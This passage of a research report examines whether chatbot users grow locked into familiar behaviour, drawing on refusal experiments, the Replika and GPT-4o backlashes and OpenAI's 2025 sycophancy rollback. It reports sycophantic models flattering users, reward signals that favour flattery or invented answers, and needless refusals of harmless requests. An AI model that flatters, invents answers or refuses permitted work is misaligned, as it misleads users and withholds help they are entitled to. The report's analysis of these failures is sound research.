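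The same paper points to another reason why unpopular refusals might persist. The researchers used six reward models, which are programs that score answers during training, to rate the five strategies. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusal strategies, and several reward models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. The nine chatbots they tested also seldom used partial compliance. If developers train with scores like these, their models will keep refusing in a way that users dislike, for reasons unrelated to users' habits.

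### When explanations stop helping

A chatbot may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such refusals in an experiment with 599 Americans. Each participant read answers, some correct and some invented, to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. In each pair, one group was told only that the system was unable to answer, and the other was also given a reason, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

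| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with a reason (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 (not a significant improvement) |

Unexplained refusals did not become more irritating when they were more frequent, but their ratings were already so close to the minimum of 1 that they had little room to fall. Explanations lost most of their value when refusals were more frequent. This may be because there were only two explanations, so people who got four refusals saw each one twice, and it may have sounded like boilerplate the second time. If so, "As an AI language model" could have annoyed people partly through repetition, and a developer that uses one considerate refusal everywhere will soon have the same problem.

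Participants preferred invented answers to refusals by about 1.5 points, even though they rated the invented answers less accurate than the correct ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could lead a model to invent answers when the right response is "I don't know". This would happen even with users who had never used a chatbot, because an answer is more satisfying than none.

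Although the refusals irritated participants, those who had seen them rated the system's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness about the same as those who had seen none. The exceptions were people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the systems that refused 0.41 points lower. However, the session took only about 17 minutes, and a month of refusals at work might damage a chatbot's reputation more.

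### Votes and abandoned conversations

In surveys, people say how they feel about a refusal. Two other kinds of evidence come from people using chatbots for their own purposes.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors talk to two models and vote for the one they prefer. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). In a 2025 study, summarised by Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*, Stefan Pasch analysed around 50,000 of the site's votes. Models won 36% of their comparisons when they gave an ordinary answer, but only 8% when they refused on ethical grounds. Voters who get a refusal can often see a full answer beside it, which must make the refusal look worse than it would alone. The figures are also not adjusted for the kinds of request that lead to refusals.

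Kireyev addresses the second problem with logs of real conversations. Models' replies vary by chance, so some people in the logs got a refusal where others with nearly identical requests got an answer. Comparing how often the two groups sent another message estimates the effect of the refusal itself. For one model, Koala-13b, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points when similar requests were compared. It shrank because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply.

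The logs covered 15 models and gave precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The style of refusal seemed to matter here too. For one version of GPT-4, terse refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6.

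The drop after a refusal was 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. If users had been growing more accustomed to compliance over this period, refusals should have driven more of them away with each version. The trend is only weak evidence against such a change in users, because the three versions may have phrased their refusals differently and attracted different users. The choice of users does affect the result. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample chosen for its risky requests.

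Stopping a conversation is also a much smaller step than cancelling a subscription. Some of these people may have gone to a competitor and others may have come back the next morning, and Kireyev's method can't distinguish between them. Both sets of logs came from research websites whose visitors were unusually keen on testing chatbots.

### Disagreeing politely

A chatbot can also object to a user's plans while still doing what the user asks. In the experiments on flattery, people gave lower ratings to chatbots that disagreed with them, but it was often unclear whether they disliked the disagreement or its tone. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) kept the disagreement the same and varied how the chatbot expressed it.

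In one experiment, 158 people imagined themselves in two situations where they were about to ignore good advice, such as ordering fast food despite high blood pressure. A chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles. The direct version gave an order, such as "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite version made a suggestion, sometimes after saying that it respected the user's choice. The third version, called verbal leakage, seemed to blurt out its disapproval by accident and then corrected itself.

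| Rating on a seven-point scale | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Feeling that the message threatened one's freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |

Politeness made the correction less irritating and more persuasive, which could help a developer that wants its chatbot to disagree with users more. But participants also found the polite chatbot dull, so a company that judges new versions by engagement might reject the most persuasive style.

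These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that a warm tone made no difference to how people took a chatbot's verdict on their quarrels. But in both tones, their chatbot judged something the user had already done, whereas the direct chatbot here told people what to do next. Reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom, is a natural response to an order. Few commercial chatbots are as blunt as the direct version, so making a real product more polite would probably help less. The participants were also playing a role and did not have to give up any real food.

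### Expecting compliance and expecting refusal

There is far more evidence that users react badly to new limits than that needless refusals teach them to stop asking. People rate refusals poorly, vote against them and sometimes abandon the conversation. Any developer whose chatbot starts to decline something it used to do should expect some of this. But the experiments don't show that past compliance makes the reaction worse. Newcomers who want a complete answer are also disappointed by a partial one, and no study compared them with people who were used to getting more. The results can be explained by users simply wanting answers at least as well as by habit.

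Interviews with writers hint that habit plays some part in how people react to refusals. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) built a chatbot that refused ordinary requests, such as drafting a story outline, and suggested what the writer could do instead. They wanted people to think about how much they relied on AI. The 22 creative writers they interviewed were often willing to accept a refusal when they were looking for ideas, and some found that it led them to turn back to their own experience or to real places. They were much less tolerant when they wanted grammar corrections or facts, because they expected software to handle such things. Those expectations came from years of using search engines and other tools as well as chatbots. The writers' reactions also depended on their beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted AI to play. Some wanted a neutral tool, some wanted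 a sympathetic collaborator, and a few enjoyed a chatbot that provoked them.

Refusals might teach people not to ask. One writer told Qin and colleagues that a refusal at the start of a project, when ideas are still unclear, might make people "give up easier". Kireyev's logs include abandoned conversations, but they don't show whether people avoided similar questions later. Overall ratings stayed stable in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, which is slight evidence against the idea, since a few refusals did not convince people that the system was useless.

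This form of lock-in would be hard to detect even if it were common. A user who asked about a medicine's side effects in 2023 and got a lecture about seeing a doctor might never raise the subject again. If they didn't complain either, logs and ratings would contain no trace of the questions they stopped asking. If the developer later loosened its rules and ran an A/B test, long-standing users would behave much as before, because they no longer ask the questions that the new version would answer. The developer could easily conclude that there was little demand for the change.

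Outdated expectations of this kind may already be common, because some models now refuse very little. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, and 18 refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6% and Claude Fable 5 refused 0.5%. Users have also complained that newer Claude models are overcautious. OpenAI promised in 2026 to reduce unnecessary refusals, but this will do little for people who have stopped asking, unless they hear about it.

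An experiment could test whether early refusals still discourage users after the chatbot stops refusing. Researchers would give newcomers a chatbot for several weeks and, for a randomly chosen half, have it refuse some harmless types of question at first. They would then remove the restriction without telling anyone and count how often each group asked those questions. If the people who had met refusals asked less often, the effect of the early overcaution would have outlasted the restriction. Later telling some of them about the change would show whether an announcement is enough to get them to ask those questions again.

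## What users wrote when their chatbot changed

Companies have several times taken a familiar chatbot away from people who had used it for months, and many of those people wrote about it on Reddit and X. None of the experiments did this. The posts record the reactions of long-term users, which a short experiment can't. But the writers selected themselves, and the changes weren't assigned to users at random.

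### The Replika update of February 2023

Replika is an app in which users talk to an AI companion with its own name and personality. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), about half of its users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month (less on longer plans), could also engage in sexual roleplay.

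On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka, the company behind the app, tightened its age checks and removed sexual roleplay for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote about feeling rejected and heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 return to the old version.

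That cut-off date fits the lock-in claim well, because Luka restored the behaviour only for people who were used to it. Luka also had a simpler commercial reason, since existing subscribers had paid for the feature and wanted their money back. The episode is weaker evidence for the claim's fourth link, that a developer keeps something it would otherwise have dropped, because a regulator had prompted the removal and Luka may never have thought the feature was a mistake.

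De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, daily posts rose from 93 to 374, and negative ones from 23 to 141. They found no rise in negativity in the same weeks of 2022, so the season wasn't responsible. They also found none after a different Replika update in June 2023, so users weren't simply complaining about any change. Posts containing "refund" rose from 3 to 321, and posts with phrases suggesting mental-health problems from 4 to 63, or 0.65% of all posts after the update.

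The software that sorted the posts by emotion could make mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion. The number of posts labelled joyful also rose, but many of these were jokes, ironic remarks or tips for getting round the new filter.

### Replika and ChatGPT compared

De Freitas and his colleagues later compared the Replika update with ChatGPT's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) summarises their study, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update as positive, neutral or negative. They also identified each post's main emotion and recorded whether it explicitly mentioned loss or mental health.

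| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main change | Sexual roleplay removed | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and was reportedly colder and less sycophantic |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Mental-health mentions among posts about attachment-related loss | About 20% | About 15% |

The mental-health figures are shares of the posts that already expressed attachment-related loss, so they don't mean that 15% of ChatGPT users, or even 15% of those posting, were in distress. The researchers looked for terms such as "depressed" and "can't cope", and De Freitas noted that the results are not clinical assessments.

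The measured increase also depends on the method. The daily counts in the earlier study of Replika imply that about 25% of posts were negative before the update and 38% afterwards. This increase of 13 percentage points is about half the increase in the later study of the same event.

Both studies compare forum posts from before and after an update, rather than following the same people over time. When the number of posts quadruples, many of the new ones may come from users who rarely post unless they are angry. The share of negative posts could then rise sharply even if most regular members felt about the same as before.

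ChatGPT's users also faced several changes at once. GPT-5 had a different manner and abilities, and GPT-4o was no longer on the menu. A rise in negative posts can't show how much each change contributed.

### Mourning a particular companion

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity, the feeling that a companion is no longer the same individual. People can feel something similar when dementia changes a relative's personality.

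If users are mourning an individual, a new model that is just as warm may not console them. It could in principle make up for the loss if they were only reacting to a drop from the warmth they were used to.

In one of the 2024 paper's surveys, 120 Replika users imagined that their companion, a pet and several favourite products had each ceased to exist. They expected to mourn the companion (64 out of 100) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed at losing the companion as at losing a favourite app or car, so grief set the companion apart. The users were probably unusually devoted, since the researchers recruited them through Replika's official forums with the help of its chief executive.

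The same paper includes two experiments with random assignment, in which users of companion apps imagined an update:

| Imagined update | Mourning (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment, 320 people** | |
| No change | 8 |
| The companion becomes cold | 51 |
| The companion becomes cold, but users can return to the old version | 39 |
| **Second experiment, 302 people** | |
| No change | 14 |
| The companion understands language better | 21 |
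| The companion can love hundreds of other users at the same time | 40 |

The option to return reduced mourning by 12 points. This doesn't isolate the effect of having a choice, because users who can go back also regain the companion. Oddly, mourning stayed as high as 39 even though nobody had to lose anything permanently. Participants may have been reacting mainly to the thought of rejection.

The rise from 14 to 21 in the second experiment is more useful for judging the lock-in claim. Participants agreed that the companion with better language skills was more capable, yet they expected to mourn the old one slightly more than if nothing had changed. Neither worse performance nor a loss of warmth can explain that. The result fits the prediction that people object to departures from what they know, even improvements. However, the effect was small, the update was imaginary, and some participants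 may have disliked having no say in it.

Some people try to rebuild a companion after an update. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who write behavioural instructions to preserve a companion's character, drawing on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. This doesn't always work. A user quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) complained that their companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5", but added that other people had moved theirs successfully. Those who succeeded were attached to a character that a newer model could also reproduce.

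How people cope with losing an AI companion seems to depend partly on whether they expect to get it back. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied five Reddit communities about AI companions, with 307,717 readable posts. In a random sample of 500 posts, one in ten was about a relationship with a companion ending or being disrupted. People who thought a change was reversible often got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. People who saw their companion as very human grieved most intensely.

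Many of these users think of the companion as separate from the company that runs it, according to a forum summary of the study, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?* So they can believe the companion still exists but the company has trapped or censored it. This may help explain why people stay and campaign, since switching to a competitor wouldn't free a companion they believe is trapped inside ChatGPT.

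### The #Keep4o movement

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, dated August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user said of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wrote that they didn't care whether GPT-5 was smarter, because plenty of smart people are unpleasant.

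These percentages are shares of all posts, including the 59% that Lai's coders could not place in any of their ten categories. Among the 611 posts that fitted at least one category, about 66% expressed attachment and 31% practical dependence.

*The GPT-4o Shock* compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first two days, nearly all of them from X. It found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The paper attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through relationships. The gap could have other causes. Different kinds of people may use X in the two countries, and nearly a third of the English posts were in a miscellaneous category that included many memes and in-jokes. The coding rules also placed ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which would have raised the figures for attachment.

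*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. It draws on 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts. The study used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, for the main coding, which identified 57,419 posts clear enough to analyse. The two most common themes, at about 15% each, were OpenAI's trustworthiness and people's experiences with GPT-4o. Only 2% of posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o.

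About 40% of the clear posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and a post could give up to two reasons. The table matches these reasons to the explanations set out at the start.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | Habit or liking |
| Style and quality of replies | 31% | Liking or better performance |
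| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | Lost choice |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | Better performance, or attachment to one model |
| Public and ethical values | 25% | None of them directly |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11% | Habit |

The reason most clearly tied to a user's own past was the least common of the six, but many people who wrote about trust were presumably describing trust that had grown over months. Only 749 posts, about 3% of those that gave any reason, cited the style or quality of replies alone. About 10% cited users' rights alone.

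These figures are provisional. One human researcher has rechecked the reasons given in 200 posts. For the six main categories, agreement with the majority classification from five AI models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other classifications have not yet been checked in the same way. The four most common reasons are within nine percentage points of one another, so their order could easily change.

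The protesters demanded more than the return of GPT-4o. They made demands in 27,560 posts, asking OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them in 46% of those posts and asking for continued access to the model in 42%. In 21%, they opposed interventions in how it behaved. In September 2025, OpenAI had confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o.

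Posting surged in August 2025 and continued at a lower level after OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It rose again around later changes and reached its highest level when OpenAI retired the model in February 2026. The continued posting after the first restoration suggests that protesters wanted more than a menu option. But OpenAI also switched sensitive conversations to another model, overriding the choice users had just regained, which makes this inference less certain. The February peak may not reflect stronger feelings either, because the campaign had been organising for six months by then.

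### Loss of choice and talk of rights

Lai also tested whether losing a choice changed how people protested. Lai used lists of words and phrases to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice. A post that said OpenAI had "forced" or "imposed" the change scored 3. Lai used other lists to identify two kinds of protest, one based on rights and fair procedure and the other on grief, friendship or betrayal.

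| How strongly the post described a loss of choice | Number of posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all or only implicitly (0 or 1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that described coercion were more than three times as likely as the others to talk about rights, but no more likely to express grief. Lai suggests that removing choice turned individual complaints into a collective campaign about rights. Brehm's theory of reactance would predict this.

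The evidence for that is weak. The whole increase comes from about 16 posts in a group of 31, and accounts averaged four posts each, so a few prolific users could have written many of them. Someone who calls a change "forced" is also likely to say "rights" in the next sentence, because both words belong to the same argument. Everyone in the sample was also already using a protest hashtag. The test can show which kinds of language go together, but not whether people would still have protested if OpenAI had kept GPT-4o as an option from the start.

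The finding of no link with grief is also uncertain. The estimates are consistent with relational protest being anywhere from a third less common to almost twice as common in posts that explicitly described losing a choice than in other posts.

### Nineteen disruptions compared

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in *Disrupted Companionship*. They compiled 30 cases in which a company changed or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship, and had enough Reddit data to analyse 19 of them. For each, they followed the relevant forums from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, collecting 7.1 million posts and comments in total. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for shifts in mood unrelated to the chatbot.

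After an average disruption, the odds that a post or comment expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress by 6%. A 10% rise in the odds is modest. If 5% of posts had expressed anxiety before, about 5.5% would afterwards. The odds of suicidal expression rose by an estimated 11.5%, but the margin of error is wide enough that they may not have changed. Complaints can evidently surge without signs of distress rising as much.

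Users reacted more strongly when a change took away something that had sustained the relationship, such as access to a model or a type of conversation. The increase in the odds of loneliness was 35% larger after these disruptions than after milder changes, and the increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger. Do and colleagues classed the removal of GPT-4o as a disruption and the overly flattering update of April 2025 as a milder change.

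The study's selection of cases makes this contrast more convincing. It included milder changes only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, but included complete shutdowns regardless. This should have exaggerated the reactions to milder changes, yet the more disruptive ones still produced stronger reactions. This suggests that losing a companion or a way of relating to it hurts users more than a change in the quality of its replies. With only 19 cases, though, a few unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

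The rise in stress faded by about 0.4% a day, which would have cancelled it out in roughly two weeks. Users may have adjusted, but unhappy ones may also have left the forum or found another app. By contrast, De Freitas and colleagues found that negative posts about Replika remained unusually common for most of the following month.

Companies gave safety, legal or similar reasons for 15 of the 30 changes, so the prospect of upsetting users does not always stop them. But the list includes only changes that happened, so it leaves out any that companies abandoned because they feared the reaction, which would be the clearest cases of lock-in.

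### The people who didn't post

People had little reason to use #Keep4o if they preferred GPT-5, never noticed the switch, or had already left ChatGPT because they found GPT-4o cloying. The 6,270 accounts in the larger collection wrote about ten posts each on average, so the collection reflects a committed group much better than ChatGPT's users as a whole. Reddit has a similar bias, and De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person.

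Estimates of how many people have a bond with a chatbot depend on what researchers count. A September 2026 poll that Boles cites found that 27% of American adults use chatbots for personal matters, a category that includes relationship advice as well as romantic chats. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports an American and British survey in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Yet fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

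Estimates based on conversation records are lower still. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. This could miss people who are attached but don't say so to the chatbot, or who show it only in some weeks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

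Even if ChatGPT had only the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in the spring of 2025, 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people, about 120 times the number of accounts in the larger #Keep4o collection. So the protest could be sincere and large while involving a very small share of ChatGPT's customers. To learn how many people might leave, a company has to look at cancellations and retention, since the posts mainly show how strongly some users feel.

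Zhao and colleagues also studied more typical users. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used AI mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. Unlike people who lose a companion without warning, they had agreed to stop and knew they could return. Still, the result suggests that the grief in the posts isn't the usual response to being without a chatbot.

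Researchers also disagree about whether to call these bonds attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) treats the reactions to the Replika and ChatGPT updates as evidence of attachment. It reports that signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds but no proof of attachment in the full psychological sense, or of a distinct behavioural addiction. The lock-in claim doesn't depend on which view is right, because a company can lose customers over a weaker bond.

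### Telling expectation from quality and choice

The posts provide good evidence that a user's history with a chatbot can matter. The protesters who wrote about months of shared conversations were mourning something newcomers had never had. For at least some users, early experience shaped what they wanted later, and they reacted when the chatbot changed. Many also felt entitled to what they had, as their talk of rights and fair treatment shows.

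It is less clear that these users had come to expect a particular manner, because people can grow attached to one companion without getting used to flattery. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people stayed to say goodbye to the cooler chatbots about as often as to the warmer ones. If GPT-4o had been plainer from the start, some users would probably still have grown attached to it and protested when it disappeared. That attachment would make a model harder to withdraw, but it wouldn't be a reason to build sycophancy into the next one.

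None of the main coding schemes for #Keep4o measured how many people wanted unearned praise. The style category in the larger study covers traits such as naturalness, empathy and an understanding of context, which OpenAI hasn't said it wants to remove. The studies also didn't test whether GPT-5 was worse at the tasks that protesters used GPT-4o for. Someone who wrote that no other model was as good may have been right, or may have been comparing a model they had learned to use with one they had tried only briefly.

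*The GPT-4o Shock* comes closest to stating the lock-in claim directly. It argues that emotional attachment makes later safety changes politically or commercially damaging, so developers and regulators have limited time to act before users become attached. This is plausible, but 150 posts from two days don't show how much the reaction harmed OpenAI or what the company would have done without it.

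Posts could provide a better test if researchers sorted them by when the writer started using the product. People who joined Replika after February 3, 2023 never had the sexual roleplay that earlier users lost. If they asked for it just as often, ordinary demand would explain most of the protest. If they seldom mentioned it, while people who had joined a few months earlier were still angry, the difference would point to habit. The same comparison would work for people who first used ChatGPT after GPT-5 became the default, as long as researchers looked for complaints about its coldness as well as mentions of older models.

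## How OpenAI weighed user approval against its own standards in 2025

Protest posts show what some users wanted, but OpenAI's decisions in 2025 are better evidence of what the company would have done without the protests. Between April and November it made ChatGPT more flattering, undid the change, replaced the default model with a less warm one, brought the old model back and then made the new one warmer. OpenAI explained several of these decisions in public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, learned more about how the company made them. Both kinds of evidence are limited because OpenAI has a reputation to protect, some of the employees spoke anonymously, and the retention figures that guided the decisions remain private.

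### Training on what users liked

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired a firm to measure the chatbot's audience in early 2023. Some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

OpenAI was also training its models on users' choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two answers and asked which was better. Staff turned these choices into a training signal they called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". People who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that early versions trained heavily on such signals did little better on internal tests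 of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one of these versions on LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, it did far better than expected. The approach also increased the number of daily users, in what one person called a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe.

The anonymous trial supports the simplest rival explanation, that people like a friendly manner whatever they are used to, because voters couldn't have been attached to a model OpenAI had not yet released. But they may have liked the model's clarity or layout as much as its friendliness, and most had presumably used other chatbots, which may have shaped their preferences.

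### The April update

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions for the April 2025 update, then gave the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which became known as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

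HH then went through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it feels. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. The company still went ahead, and finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. OpenAI later wrote that it had done so because the people who tried the model liked it, and that this was "the wrong call".

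OpenAI and its employees give different accounts of the warning. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some worried more about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. By OpenAI's account, the company missed the problem, while by the employees' account, staff had identified it and the company gave more weight to the usage figures. Either way, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

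Users complained about the update immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to restrain the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Fortune noted that the update had broken the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy.

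### How the thumbs signal tipped the balance

HH's training included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says this signal, together with other changes, weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It has not published the formula, but an invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose that training scores each answer with a weighted average of the primary signal and the thumbs signal. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from the thumbs. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the totals are:

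honest: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

At w = 0.2 the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66, but at w = 0.4 the flattering one does, by 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking changes at w = 1/3, even though the honest answer's lead on the primary signal stays the same. The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the honest answer ahead, but raising it again to 0.4 puts the flattering one ahead.

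OpenAI thinks that changes to ChatGPT's memory and newer training data may have contributed too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. So the thumbs signal was probably one of several causes. Removing it altogether would also discard useful feedback, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

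### The version that came back

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and told the public that it was more balanced. Yet Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

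GG's flattery therefore survived for a technical reason unrelated to what users expected, although keeping a sycophantic model in place after criticising it looks like lock-in from the outside. A model's manner and abilities come together, so going back to an older manner can also mean going back to weaker coding. OpenAI did adjust the restored version's system prompt, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts change a model's answers less than further training does.

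### Why test users and the public disagreed

People in the A/B test had liked HH, but many of those who wrote about it online hated it. OpenAI at first blamed its reliance on short-term feedback, which didn't capture how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That account fits the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which the friendlier chatbots lost much of their advantage over a month. But it can't explain complaints that came within a day or two, before anyone could have tired of HH.

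A more likely explanation is that an A/B test reports averages. Suppose 90% of users become 2 percentage points more likely to return the next day, and the other 10% become 10 points less likely. Average retention rises by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points, so the test looks like a success even though one user in ten strongly dislikes the new version. Those users also have more reason to speak up in public than the users who mildly prefer it. This is an inference, since OpenAI hasn't released the distribution of reactions.

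The people in the test were ChatGPT users, so many of them were presumably used to GPT-4o's existing manner. They still preferred HH, which suggests that how much they liked a model's manner mattered more than how familiar it was, at least for a change towards more flattery. OpenAI also responded to users within days, as the third link of the claim requires. But users were pushing OpenAI back towards its own standard, so the fourth link, in which a company keeps something it would otherwise have dropped, did not apply.

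### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default on August 7, it also scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

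Other observers also thought the change was an improvement. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* described the tone as frostier and the change as broadly responsible, though insufficient. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems. OpenAI had thus changed the default for hundreds of millions of people and reduced flattery, even though many of them had rewarded it with their ratings.

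Users then protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some mourned lost companions and broken work routines, and some suspected that the automatic model picker was sending them to cheaper, weaker models. On Sunday, August 10, Altman said GPT-4o would return, and by Tuesday every paying user could select it.

OpenAI's executives admitted less than many protesters wanted, and neither Turley nor Altman said that GPT-4o's flattery had been right. Turley told Heath, in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that failing to keep GPT-4o available "at least in the interim, was a miss". He said that OpenAI had removed it for simplicity rather than to save money, because the vast majority of users only ever use the default. Mint's *Sam Altman warns some ChatGPT users are using AI in ‘self-destructive ways’* (2025) quotes Altman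 as saying that it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people relied on for their work. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that he put the share of users in one-sided emotional relationships with a model at "a very small percentage". When asked whether he had grieved for GPT-4o himself, he answered, "I had not an ounce of that."

Turley also told Heath that ChatGPT's use had risen since GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI gave way to a vocal group while total use was growing. Interest in the new release could have hidden some cancellations, and losing paying subscribers costs more than losing the same number of free users. Still, the reversal is clear evidence for the third link, and it suggests that a company may act on a protest before it sees any overall loss of users.

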